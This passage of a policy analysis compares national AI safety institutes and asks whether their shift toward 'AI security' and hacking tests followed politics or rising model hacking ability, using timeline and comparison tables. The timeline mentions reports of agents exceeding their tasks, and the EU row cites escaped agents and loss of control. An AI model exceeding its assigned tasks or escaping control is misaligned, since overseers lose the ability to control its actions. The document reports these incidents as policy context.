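| April–July 2025 | Models begin to complete such tasks | Companies ask for a pause of the AI Act | US center told to focus on cyberattacks and weapons; EU code covers hacking |
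| November–December 2025 | Hacking ability doubles about every eight months | EU proposes its omnibus; Japan adopts its first plan | Japan's prime minister asks for "AI security" |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | Japan drafts missions on trust and competitiveness | French council's note; Japan drafts a national security mission |
| June–July 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US export controls; Japan's second plan | YATA-Shield; South Korea's security model |
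| August–December 2026 | Reports of agents exceeding their tasks; GPT-6.2 Astra | US accord with six companies | Britain and Canada renew an "AI security" partnership; INESIA publishes hacking tests |

Britain renamed its AI institute more than six weeks before any model completed one of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. The institute had tracked hacking since 2023, so officials might have foreseen the risk. That could justify more work on cyberattacks, but politics better explains the new name because officials also dropped bias as a topic. Models' hacking ability does explain the institute's move to harder test networks in 2026. Mythos Preview had beaten the old network, so the institute could no longer use it to tell the best models apart.

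Japan is the most mixed case. Its prime minister asked for "AI security" almost four months before Mythos Preview, but the cabinet made hacking ability a specific task for the institute only after the model appeared. South Korea had already included hacking among the risks its institute was set up to address in 2024. Its plan for a security model came a month after the American order, and Park links the two directly. The newspaper ETNews reported that South Korea's presidential AI council also promised in September to make security a basic principle at every stage of AI development.

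| Body | Better explanation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Politics for the name; better models for the tests | The name came first, the harder tests after Mythos |
| United States | Politics for the 2025 mandate; better models for the 2026 controls | The mandate came ten months before Mythos |
| EU AI Office | Neither for the mandate; escaped agents for its formal questions | The code already covered hacking and loss of control |
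| Japan | Both | An early request for "AI security", then a specific task |
| South Korea | Better models and fear of losing access | Hacking was a founding risk; new plans followed the controls |
| France | Neither for the mandate; better models probably for the first tests | Security was part of the founding purpose |
| Canada | Neither | A shooting led to its review of OpenAI |
| Singapore | Better models, to a small extent | A taskforce on AI cyber threats in October 2026 |
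| Australia | An incident | The planned regulator followed the Medicare breach |

The institutes added much of their new testing because AI models got better at hacking. But Japan's draft mission to make its AI industry more competitive and the EU's delay of its rules on hiring tools have to be explained by politics, even where the same government was also responding to Mythos.
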